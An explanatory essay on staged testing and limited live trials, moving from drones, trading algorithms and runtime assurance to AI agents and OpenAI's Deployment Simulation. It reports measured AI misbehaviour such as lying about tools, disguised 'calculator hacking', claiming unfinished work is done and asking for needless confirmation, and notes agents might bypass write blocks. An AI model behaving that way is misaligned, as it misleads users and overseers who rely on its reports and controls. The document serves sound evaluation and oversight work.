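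The company has to choose the number of runs in advance and count every attempt. If it restarts the count after each failure without changing anything, a program that fails 1% of its flights will reach 300 clean ones in a row after about 1,900 flights on average, and will appear to have passed. The company should therefore restart the count only after it has found and corrected the cause of the failure, and the corrected program has passed a test that reproduces the old fault.

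A live failure also casts doubt on the earlier stages. If the drone drops suddenly because of a delay that the bench should have reproduced, the 473 bench flights did not test the drone's response to that delay, and the engineers have to correct the bench before its results count again.

Passing the live trial supports a failure rate below 1%, but a company making 1,000 deliveries a day could still have up to ten failures daily. If it can tolerate only one failure a month, it needs a rate below about 1 in 30,000, which takes 90,000 flights without a failure to support. Most of those flights can only happen in service, so the company would have to keep counting failures, and keep the old program ready to take over, for at least three months after lifting the limits.

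## Limited live trials

The 300 live flights in the drone company's promotion rule are the first in which the new program's commands reach the motors. The program may still have a serious fault, so the company limits the harm the program could do before somebody stops it.

### Ways to limit exposure

The damage from a fault depends on how often it occurs, how much harm each occurrence does and how long it continues. Suppose a faulty trading program sends 50 orders a second, each worth €2,000. If a trader needs 90 seconds to notice and stop it, the program will have sent 4,500 orders worth €9 million. An automatic cap of €100,000 on the total value of its orders would stop it after one second.

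Engineers can limit several things at once, but every limit also removes something from the evidence.

| Limit | Example for the delivery drone | What the trial then can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Only over the company's own fields | Gusts between buildings |
| Time | Two hours a day, with engineers on duty | Faults that take longer to build up |
| Number of users | 20 volunteer customers | How strangers behave around a drone |
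| Money at risk | Parcels worth less than €30 | Theft of valuable parcels |
| Speed and altitude | At most 5 metres per second and 30 metres up | The overflow above 327 metres |
| Actions that can't be undone | The drone carries parcels but doesn't lower them | Faults in lowering the parcel |

It is best to relax one limit at a time. If the company allows night flights and heavier parcels in the same week and the drone starts to wobble, engineers won't know whether the colder night air or the extra weight is the cause.

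Whether staff can undo an action matters as much as its size. A company can restore an old version of its software in minutes, but it can't unsend an email. Sometimes the new version saves data in a format the old one can't read, so going back causes a second failure. Engineers should therefore rehearse going back to the old version before the trial starts.

### Envelope expansion

An aircraft's *flight envelope* is the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres in which it can fly safely. In *envelope expansion*, test pilots begin well inside the predicted range and work outwards in small steps. After each step, engineers compare the measurements with their predictions and decide whether the pilot may go further.

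*Flutter* shows why the steps have to be small. Above a certain speed, the air feeds energy into a vibrating wing faster than the structure can absorb it, and the wing may break within seconds. At each new speed the crew sets the wing vibrating, for instance with a sharp tap on the stick, and engineers measure the *damping*, or how quickly the vibration dies away.

Suppose the damping is 5% at 300 knots, 4% at 340 and 3% at 380. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 500 knots, so a team that wants a 15% margin would plan to stop at about 435. At 400 knots, however, the damping is 1.5% instead of the predicted 2.5%. A line through the last two points reaches zero at 420 knots, the next planned test speed. The team should stop and find out why the prediction was wrong.

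A few flights can justify each step because the damping shows how close the aircraft is to failure. Counting failures would take hundreds of flights, as it did for the drone. But the method only works for faults that give some warning. The drone program that stores height in a 16-bit number gives none, since it works normally at 320 metres and fails at 328.

### Canary releases

Software companies often release a new version to a small part of their live traffic first. They call this a *canary release*, after the birds that miners carried to detect poisonous gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial, time-limited deployment followed by an evaluation. The rest of the service stays on the old version as the control group.

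Releasing a new version to a small share of traffic can greatly reduce the number of failed requests. A service that handles a million requests a day receives about 41,700 an hour. If a new version fails 20% of requests and engineers take an hour to remove it, a full release causes about 8,300 failures, while a release to 1% of the traffic causes about 83.

The same small share makes rarer faults hard to find. In one hour, 1% of the traffic is about 417 requests. The chance of seeing a fault that affects one request in 1,000 is then 1 − 0.999^417, or 34%, so an hour without trouble is weak evidence that the fault is absent. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the company would have to run the canary for just over seven hours or raise its share to about 7% for an hour. After a full release, the same fault would affect about 42 requests an hour.

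Because the old version sometimes fails too, engineers need separate failure rates for the old and new versions. Google gives the example of a canary that receives 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of its requests. The failure rate for the whole service rises by only one percentage point, which engineers might mistake for ordinary variation. The measurements should also cover only the time the canary is running. If an unrelated fault struck just before a 30-minute canary began, an errors-per-hour measure would include it and could make a good release look faulty.

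Google warns against replacing the whole system and comparing its performance before and after, because traffic changes over time. A Monday release would serve business customers, while Sunday's figures would come from weekend users. Even with a control group, a canary run at 3 a.m. probably won't expose faults that appear only under heavy traffic.

Companies also have to decide whether to send a share of requests or a share of customers to the new version. If each request has a 1% probability of going to the new version, a customer who makes 100 requests in a day has a 63% chance of using it at least once that day. A "1% release" could therefore affect most of the service's regular customers. Assigning 1% of customers to the new version keeps the other 99% from using it, but exposes the chosen customers to all of its faults.

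Google recommends growing the canary in stages. In the tiny first stage, engineers check only for clear problems such as crashes and failed requests. Later stages are larger, so they can reveal subtler problems such as slower responses. Google suggests tracking no more than about a dozen measures, because more measures produce more false alarms, which lead staff to ignore the results.

The evidence that canaries work comes mostly from companies that use or sell the tools. Waze, a navigation app that Google owns, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*. Dauginis and Chen say in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that their company, CloudKitchens, uses canaries for more than 80% of its service releases. They expect canaries to matter more as AI tools write more of the code.

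### Trading algorithms

EU law requires firms to set limits on a trading algorithm before deploying it. Under Article 8 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), numbered 2017/589, these limits cover the number of financial instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the size of the positions the algorithm builds up, and the number of trading venues.

The firm needs several limits because no single one covers every failure. A cap of €10,000 per order doesn't prevent a faulty algorithm from sending 100,000 orders, and a cap of 100 orders doesn't prevent one of them from being worth €50 million. A position limit stops an algorithm that keeps buying, but not one that buys and sells the same shares all day at a small loss each time.

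Under Article 5, a person chosen by senior management must authorise the deployment, and the firm must record who made and who approved each material change. Article 7 requires firms to do most of the testing beforehand in a separate environment. The regulation's preamble calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring at the start, even if the algorithm has already worked on another exchange. An algorithm tuned to one exchange's prices and delays may well behave differently on the next.

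Article 8 sets no figures for the limits and doesn't specify how long they should last or what evidence justifies raising them, so a firm could comply with limits too high to protect anyone. A single figure for all shares would be hard to choose, though, because an order that is tiny for a large bank's shares could double the price of a small company's shares.

The article has applied since 3 January 2018, and Better Regulation's *Controlled deployment of algorithms* lists no known changes to it. In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a briefing for national supervisors, partly because their practices had diverged. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the briefing isn't binding. It calls for new tests after any change that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, and stress tests at twice the heaviest traffic of the previous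 six months. Firms must also have "hard blocks", which automatically stop any order that breaks a limit, without waiting for a trader's decision. Britain kept its own version of the rules, which requires a *kill switch* that immediately withdraws all orders not yet carried out, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys.

Without effective limits, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012. Staff had installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused an old switch, which on the eighth server started an obsolete program that sent out a large number of orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, and the obsolete program started there too.

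A canary release deliberately runs two versions at once, which Knight did by accident. Engineers therefore have to test the versions together as well as separately, and the kill switch should stop trading without depending on either of them.

### A trusted program in reserve

Some limits have to be enforced faster than a person can act. In *runtime assurance*, a simple, well-understood program monitors a more complex controller and takes over when the controller is about to cross a limit. This helps with controllers such as neural networks, whose behaviour engineers can't fully check in advance. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a "trust gap" that runtime assurance could help to close. Operators won't allow much live testing of such a controller until they trust it, but they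 need that testing to trust it.

The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the limit. Suppose the drone must stay below 50 metres and is climbing at 5 metres per second. If the backup program takes 0.2 seconds to respond and then slows the climb by 2.5 metres per second every second, the drone rises 1 metre before it starts to slow and another 5 metres while slowing, so the backup has to take over by 44 metres. At a climb rate of 2 metres per second, it can wait until almost 49. The monitor therefore repeatedly calculates what would happen if the backup took over now, and intervenes when waiting any longer would take the drone past the limit.

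A sudden switch can be rough and may waste a test that was going well. The alternative is to mix the two programs' commands gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use this rule:

command = (1 − *λ*) × main controller's command + *λ* × backup's command, where *λ* = *e*^(−*βh*)

Here *h* is the room that would remain if the backup took over now, and *β* sets how sharply the backup's share of control grows as that room shrinks. Suppose *β* is 1 per metre, the drone's main program commands a climb of 5 metres per second, and the backup commands level flight. With 3 metres to spare, the backup's share is 5% and the drone climbs at 4.75 metres per second. With 1 metre to spare, the share is 37% and the climb slows to about 3.2 metres per second. With nothing to spare, the backup has full control.

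Singletary and colleagues tested the method in September 2024 on the X-62A, an F-16 fighter modified for research, in 14 tests over five flights. They set limits on altitude, position and *g*-force, first separately and then in combination, and a human pilot tried to break them. In one test, the system kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor.

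In the *g*-force test, the measured force briefly exceeded the 4 *g* limit by a fraction of a *g*. Capping the command was supposed to guarantee the limit, because in the mathematical model the force can't overshoot the command, but the real aircraft didn't follow the model exactly. The overshoot was harmless, but it shows that a proof of safety depends on how accurate the model of the aircraft is, and that engineers should set the programmed limit slightly below the real one.

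Wind could cause a larger error, because the model leaves it out. The backup makes a level U-turn to stay inside a boundary. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the turn has a radius of about 2.4 kilometres, so an aircraft flying straight at the boundary must start turning at least that far away. A tailwind of 20 metres per second would push it about 370 metres further by the time it was flying parallel to the boundary.

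A pilot who tries to exceed the limits is a demanding test, but an AI controller might fail differently, for example by reversing its commands many times a second. The X-62A has also flown under AI control. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that teams in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop testing before live flights. One team trained a new type of neural network and flew it within six months. In 2023 AI programs flew the aircraft in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, and DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights. These flights were still limited, because the aircraft did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents.

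Tests that combine a neural network with runtime assurance have mostly used smaller vehicles. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues used drones to stand in for spacecraft inspecting another spacecraft, while the runtime assurance system enforced limits on position and velocity.

Hobbs and colleagues have since reported a test in orbit, in which a neural network on a small satellite chose where to point a sensor. The sensor had to point within 30 degrees of a target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Beforehand, the team had run thousands of simple simulations, ten processor-in-the-loop tests and eight hardware-in-the-loop tests. In the processor tests, they found an error in calculating the pointing commands and saw that the network was sending them too often for the satellite to settle. In orbit,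 about 1,250 seconds into the test, the network correctly turned the sensor more than 30 degrees from its target to keep clear of the Sun.

A separate watchdog program, trained on simulations, estimated how likely the network was to meet both requirements. Its estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the network missed the target. One event isn't enough to tell how often such a program raises false alarms. The ground tests matched the flight closely, but the team made that comparison afterwards, using the satellite's actual starting position. The match is good evidence that the simulator was accurate, though not that the team could have forecast the flight. The team has left its analysis of the runtime assurance to later work.

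In road tests, Bhadani and colleagues put a simple safety controller between their learned car-following controller and the car. The learned controller generated a fuel-saving speed, and the safety controller adjusted it based on the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap was closing. Their 2021 highway trial used five to ten automated cars, each with a trained safety operator.

A backup can also hide the faults that a trial is meant to find. If it takes over and saves the drone three times in 300 flights, all 300 deliveries succeed even though the new program has failed three times. The company should log every takeover as a failure. The backup also needs its own sensors, so that one false reading can't affect both programs.

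### The dispute over safety drivers

Companies that test automated cars on public roads often rely on a *safety driver*, a person who watches the road and takes over if the car makes a mistake. In *End Public ‘Shadow’ Driving!*, DeKort (2019) objects that this practice assumes a person can react fast enough to prevent harm. He calls it a myth that such driving is the best or only way to develop a driverless car, and would instead rely on simulation, systems engineering and a fixed set of scenarios that the car must master.

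The driver's attention matters as well as their reaction time. At 44 miles per hour, a car covers about 20 metres a second. An alert driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes hard stops in about 60 metres. A driver who first has to look up and work out what is happening might need several more seconds, and the car travels another 20 metres in each. Better software makes it harder to stay alert because mistakes become rarer. A car that averages 25 miles per hour and makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 miles makes one every 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

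On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 110 metres away. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict where she was going. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid needless braking. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

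The safety driver had been looking at her phone. By the arithmetic above, a driver watching the road could have stopped in time if she had seen Herzberg from about as far away as the sensors did, though that was harder in the dark. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and failing to guard against the complacency that automation encourages. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

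Developers reply that better supervision can solve much of this. Uber went back to public roads in December 2018 with two people in each car, a system that monitored the driver's attention and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Waymo published some evidence in 2020 that safety drivers prevent collisions. In about 6 million miles of automated driving, mostly with safety drivers, its cars had 18 collisions or minor contacts, and it estimated from simulations that 29 more would have happened if the drivers hadn't taken over. The estimate depends on Waymo's own simulator, and its drivers may have been better trained and supervised than Uber's. Developers also argue that cars on public roads meet situations nobody thinks to simulate.

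DeKort's alternative is weak because simulated pedestrians and cyclists behave only as their programmers expect. The Tempe crash doesn't support relying on the driver either. Safety drivers are best suited to catching mistakes that develop slowly, such as choosing the wrong lane. For anything that leaves less than about three seconds to react, the car needs an automatic safeguard, which testers should try on a closed track first.

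### What only live trials show

People change their behaviour in response to a new controller. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reviews NASA flights from 2006 to 2008 in which a neural network adjusted an aircraft's controls to compensate for simulated damage. The aircraft's pitch response improved slightly with some control-surface faults, but with others the aircraft occasionally rocked from side to side as the pilot's corrections made the motion worse. The pilot was adapting to the aircraft while the network was also adapting, so a recording of either could not have shown this result. In 2009, NASA began a new project, partly to make such controls more intuitive for pilots.

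Controllers also change their own inputs. A drone's prop wash can disturb its barometer, and a trading algorithm that buys a thinly traded share pushes up the price, then may read the rise as a trend and buy more. In software, a customer's first request might go to the canary and the second to the old version. Google points out that the canary's response can change the customer's next request, so a faulty canary can make the old version look faulty too.

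Live traffic also produces combinations of conditions that nobody thought to test. If a fault needs three independent conditions, each present in one request in 100, it occurs about once in a million requests. In the service with a million requests a day, that is about once a day at full traffic but only once in 100 days in a 1% trial, so a short trial will probably miss it.

Other problems appear only as the trial grows. Suppose the new version makes three database queries for each request and the old version makes one. At 1% of traffic, the database load rises by 2%, too little to notice. At 10% it rises by 20%, and at 50% it doubles. A company that expands the trial in these steps can see the trend and stop before a full release triples the load.

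## Applying the stages to AI agents

An AI agent works in a loop, like the altitude-hold program. It takes an action, such as a database query or an email, reads the result and chooses the next action. Suppose the delivery company uses an agent to handle complaints. The agent looks up the delivery, decides whether the customer deserves a refund, pays it if so, and writes to the customer. Its plant is the company's records, the payment service and the customers.

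Engineers can copy parts of an AI agent's environment more exactly than they can simulate a drone, since a copied database matches the original at the moment of copying. They can't copy the customers or the outside companies whose services the agent uses. Agents also vary from run to run, so testers have to repeat each case many times.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) sorts the differences between test and real environments into four kinds: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment responds, and what counts as success. A test of the complaints agent could have all four. Its records might be tidier than the real ones, its payment tool might accept requests that the real one rejects, its refunds might reach accounts at once instead of the next day, and its scoring might reward fast replies when the company cares about correct ones.

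The table matches the stages for agents with those for control programs.

| Stage for an agent | Closest stage for a control program | What is real | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated tools | Software-in-the-loop | The agent | Errors and odd replies from the real tools |
| Cloned services and code | Hardware-in-the-loop | The agent, the software and a copy of the data | Outside services, people, changes since the copying |
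| Live inputs with writes blocked | Shadow mode | The agent and everything it reads | Whatever follows a write |
| Writes to a disposable copy | Integrated rig | The agent, its inputs and the code that carries out its writes | Reactions from people and other systems |
| Limited live permissions | Limited live trial | Everything within the limits | Whatever the limits exclude |

### Imitated tools and imitated customers

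In the cheapest test, a language model simulates the agent's tools. When the agent asks for a delivery record, the model makes up a plausible one, so the test needs no database and can't damage one. *EnvSimBench* (2026) examines whether language models can reliably replace real software this way, and notes that earlier work on simulated tools hadn't defined fidelity as something to measure.

Even low error rates matter because agents use their tools so often. If a simulated tool gives a wrong answer to 1% of requests, a task with 200 requests has only a 13% chance of finishing without a wrong answer.

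Error messages are particularly easy to get wrong in a simulation. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 recorded exchanges with the real tools, half of them failures. Each simulation started from the state the real service had been in, so any remaining difference came from the simulator's own logic. On two measures of text similarity, the simulated tools' replies were about three times as close to the real ones as those of a simpler imitation, which produced generic errors instead of Lark's own codes. An agent might respond to "no permission for this folder" by asking for access, but it can do little with "request failed". Even a very similar reply can contain a serious mistake, such as a refund of €200 instead of €20.

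Simulated users can make agents look better than they are. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 language models playing users on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The simulated users were easier to deal with, which raised the agents' success rates, and they gave uniformly positive feedback where real people expressed some dissatisfaction. Testing a complaints agent only on such users would leave out difficult customers, the hardest part of its job. The benchmark's automatic scores were also unrelated to how good people thought the service was.

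*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that synthetic environments still differ substantially from real ones, and warns that agents can overfit to the limited range of situations in these environments. Testing an agent with simulated tools is therefore a good way to find out whether it misreads its instructions, but a poor way to estimate how often it will succeed in live operation.

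### Running the command in a copy first

A copy of the real files or services removes much of the guesswork, and an agent can use one both before and during its work. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes CAPER, a system for agents that type commands into a computer. Before each command, CAPER takes a snapshot of the agent's *container*, an isolated environment that holds its files. It then runs the command, holds back the output and gives an approver a report of what happened. If the approver accepts the result, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. Otherwise, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the command was rejected, so it can try something else.

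The report is useful because it is often hard to tell from a command what it will do. "Run the clean-up script" sounds harmless until the report shows that the script deleted 4,000 customer files. CAPER also keeps the result that the approver checked. If a system instead tries an action in a copy and then repeats it on the live system, something may change between the two runs, such as a customer withdrawing a complaint.

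*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) argues for running an action rather than having a model predict its outcome. In its example, an agent is about to publish a document without the necessary redactions. Running the action in a separate copy reveals the disclosure, and the agent's revised draft is assessed again. Each verdict applies only to one action in one situation and depends on the existing safety checks, so a leak that nobody wrote a check for would still pass.

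The method doesn't extend to systems outside the copy. CAPER switches off outgoing network access because restoring a snapshot can't retrieve data that has already left. It still records each attempted connection, with the destination and the files the program had read. This log would show an attempt to send customer records abroad, but CAPER couldn't try out the complaints agent's refunds and emails.

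A copy can also cover a whole network. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that tries each countermeasure on a model of the current network before using it. This can catch a response that would do more harm than the attack, such as cutting off the only working server that translates website names into addresses. But if the model lacks a server added that morning, the test can't show how a countermeasure would affect that server.

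Engineers also have to decide how much of a task to check at once. *Cordon* (2026) explains that an early check can stop damage but covers little of what the agent does, while a later one covers more but may come too late. It proposes holding back the effects of a whole task until a check has examined them together. Suppose the complaints agent may pay refunds of up to €100. Ten refunds of €90 to the same customer would each pass an individual check, but a check of the whole task should catch the €900 total.

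### Live websites with the last click blocked

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* recommends shadow mode as the top layer of testing for agents, above tests of single components, of connections to tools and of complete tasks. Because an agent acts through its tools as it works, testers have to withhold the new version's answers from users and also let it read data but not write it.

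*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, including purchases, bookings and job applications. A person first completed each task so that the team could identify the one request that would submit the order or form. When an agent attempted the task, software in the browser captured and blocked that request but let all other traffic through. A language model then compared the contents of the blocked request with those of the person's request.

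The block worked in all 153 human runs. By the rule of three, that record is still compatible with a failure rate of about 2%, so the block could have failed in some of the agents' 1,224 runs. An agent might also find a route that no person took, such as placing its order through a site's live chat.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks, the best result among eight models, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. All eight models failed the same 68 tasks. These scores are far below the same models' reported scores on websites and computers set up for testing, though part of the gap comes from differences between the tasks. The models date from early 2026 at the latest, so newer ones may do better.

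The failures are better evidence for testing on live sites. Websites often blocked the agents as bots, which a private copy of a shop would not need to do. For six of the eight models, many runs reached the final confirmation page but ended without submitting. A test limited to finding information would have missed this, though stopping there might be welcome when an agent is spending somebody else's money. Zhang and colleagues also caution that the scores depend on the software that connected the models to the browser.

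Blocking the last request means the agent never sees what happens afterwards, such as a message that the card was declined, so the test can't show whether it would order twice. The team also had to exclude tasks with several irreversible steps and tasks with payments it couldn't safely intercept, although mistakes in those tasks could be among the most expensive.

Blocked writes can also make a good agent look bad. Suppose the complaints agent orders a refund and then checks the account. Shadow mode blocks the refund, so the agent may order it again, much as the altitude program in shadow kept adding to its error because the drone never responded.

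### GitHub's four steps

Giving the agent somewhere harmless to write solves that problem. GitHub, which hosts software projects, includes this step in the sequence it recommends for *agentic workflows*, automated jobs in which an AI agent sorts bug reports, investigates failed tests or updates documentation. GitHub (2026) released the feature as a public preview on 11 June.

GitHub's *Safe Rollout* sets out four steps. A *repository* is the place where a project keeps its code.

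| Step | What the agent may do | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | Report its findings | Is its analysis useful? |
| Staged | Propose specific changes, which appear as a preview | What would it do? |
| Shadow evaluation | Make real changes in a separate, non-production repository | Do its changes work as intended? |
| Direct production writes | Change the live project | How does it perform in use? |

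In GitHub's "shadow evaluation", the agent performs real writes, but to a place where mistakes don't matter. GitHub's staged step is closer to shadow mode in the usual sense, which is how AWS uses "shadow". Two teams that both say they have "shadow tested" an agent may therefore have learned quite different things.

GitHub can skip an agent's writes cleanly because the agent doesn't carry them out itself. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, one program records the agent's requests, and a separate program with more permissions checks their format, number and targets before acting on them. In a staged run, the agent does its full analysis and a preview replaces each change, according to GitHub's *Staged Mode*. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says this design assumes that agents will try to read and write things they shouldn't.

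GitHub considers the staged step sufficient when the main risk is bad judgement. If the agent's job is to label bug reports, a person can read 50 proposed labels and see whether they make sense. A shadow evaluation becomes necessary when writing to the repository might itself go wrong. For example, two customers might report the same fault within a second of each other, which starts two runs of the workflow. Each run's preview shows a sensible new task for the developers. The team discovers that it has two tasks for one fault only when both runs write to the same repository.

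The guidance also says that, to judge the results, teams should save the agent's predictions when it makes them, for the same reason that hospitals should in a silent trial. If a label is later changed, the record should show whether a trusted person or another automated tool changed it, because only the person's change is good evidence that the agent was wrong. GitHub suggests keeping predictions and corrections in a third repository and treating the practice repository as disposable.

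GitHub doesn't specify how many successful runs an agent needs before moving up a step. Using the earlier arithmetic, a team could require 300 acceptable proposals, each from a separate bug report, before allowing live changes. The practice repository also leaves out some consequences of mistakes, such as an angry reply from a volunteer when the agent closes a bug report that was still valid.

### Live permissions and the limits of undo

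Engineers can also limit an agent's live permissions by type of action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes the coding agent Claude Code, whose modes range from asking the user before every use of a tool to running on its own. If an agent asks every time, approving 200 requests at ten seconds each takes the user 33 minutes, and after 150 harmless requests the user will probably stop reading them.

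Asking a person to approve only irreversible actions would take much less time than asking about every action. The SENTINEL-RL security agent is allowed to isolate an email or end a user's session on its own, but needs a person's authorisation to wipe data. It must also attach a script for reversing each action it proposes.

How well an agent's changes can be undone depends on what it has changed. Changes to files can be undone almost perfectly. *NaSh* (2025) proposes keeping an agent's changes in a separate layer on top of the real disk, so that the user can later accept or discard them. Each command would have its own layer, so the user could reverse an early mistake and keep the good work that followed.

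Reversing an action in a service such as payments requires a second action that makes up for the first. *POLAR* (2026) reviews two systems that do this. SagaLLM plans a compensating step for each action and runs these steps in reverse order after a failure, while STRATUS keeps a list of what the agents have done so that an "undo agent" can work back through it. *POLAR* itself proposes working out the recovery steps before anybody approves the action, so that the approver can inspect them.

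Undoing an action may not put things back as they were. A customer who receives €200 by mistake and loses it the next day has seen both transactions. *Parallax* (2026) acknowledges that its method of undoing actions may not work for sent emails, published messages or requests to other companies, and recommends human approval for such irreversible actions. The delivery company might let its agent read records and draft replies freely and pay small refunds up to a daily total, but delay every email by ten minutes so that staff can stop it.

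### Replaying recent conversations through an unreleased model

These methods test one agent on one job. Developers of general-purpose models also want to know, before release, how often a model will misbehave across millions of ordinary conversations. Collections of difficult test questions don't measure this, because they consist mostly of requests that rarely come up.

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method it calls *Deployment Simulation*, which replays recent conversations through an unreleased model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the details in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The procedure has five steps:

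1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with a released model.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
4. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have another model count the known kinds.
5. After release, count the same things in real conversations and compare.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, dated August 2025 to March 2026. It removed identifying information and included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts are less informative about those uses.

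The researchers counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or conversations, such as hate speech or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished work it hasn't done.

OpenAI's older tests use real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, and they cover nine of the 20 kinds of misbehavior that Deployment Simulation forecasts. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one of these nine kinds rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the older tests did so in 7.

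Three of the older tests' six misses were ties, because those tests found no extremist content from any of the models and so couldn't predict a rise or a fall. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the older tests in 7, a much smaller lead. The ties are still a real weakness, since the rate of extremist content did change each time. In the 14 cases where rates changed less, the older tests did slightly better, with 9 correct to the simulation's 8.

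Deployment Simulation also estimates how often each behaviour will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15 or about 7. That figure doesn't reflect grading errors, because the same grading model counted the misbehaviour before and after release. If the grading model misses half of all lies, the forecast and the measured rate will both be too low but can still agree.

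### Forecasts that failed

The simulation's largest error was on *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so the simulation predicted a sharp fall when the rate in fact roughly tripled.

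The table shows three behaviours for which the simulation came closer than assuming no change from the previous model, and three for which it did worse. Rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate | Forecast off by | "No change" off by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
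| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The simulation came closer than the "no change" guess for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would do better overall. They point out that it did do better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is limited evidence for the simulation, because nobody knows before release which rates will change, and selecting the large changes afterwards is bound to make the "no change" guess look bad.

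The evidence that the simulation predicts better than the older tests is also weaker than the headline result. The team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The April forecasts were blind to the results, but they came too late to guide the release. They beat rate estimates based on the older tests for 8 of 9 behaviours, while the March forecasts won 7 of 9 by a margin that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.13). The researchers then found a mistake that had put the older tests at a disadvantage, and correcting it reduced the April score to 6 of 9. They say this last result shouldn't count as confirmation.

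The method is also limited to simulating the next response. The user never reacts to it, so a fault that builds up over a long conversation, like the steering program's drift of 2 centimetres at a time, cannot develop. In early experiments the team found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. I expect the lack of later turns to matter more for some behaviours, such as encouraging emotional dependence, than for one-off false claims.

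The method can also miss rare behaviours. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure any that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A disastrous failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has succeeded only once so far. A retrospective test on GPT-5.1 showed that the search would have found calculator hacking before that model's release. A search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new, which fits the team's prediction but is little evidence of how sensitive the search is.

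### Where the largest errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model for different things, or because the simulation handles the same requests differently from the live service. To separate the two causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and requests then matched real use, so any difference in the results came from the test environment. To measure the effect of changing requests, they compared this replay with their original one, which used the previous model's conversations.

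The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated its responses through different software from the live service, and they have since fixed the mismatch. This is encouraging because repairing a test environment is easier than predicting what users will ask next month.

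Checking the environment separately also guards against trusting a forecast that is right only because two errors cancel. If the environment halves the apparent rate of a behaviour and a change in users' requests doubles the real rate, the forecast will be exactly right, but it may be badly wrong at the next release.

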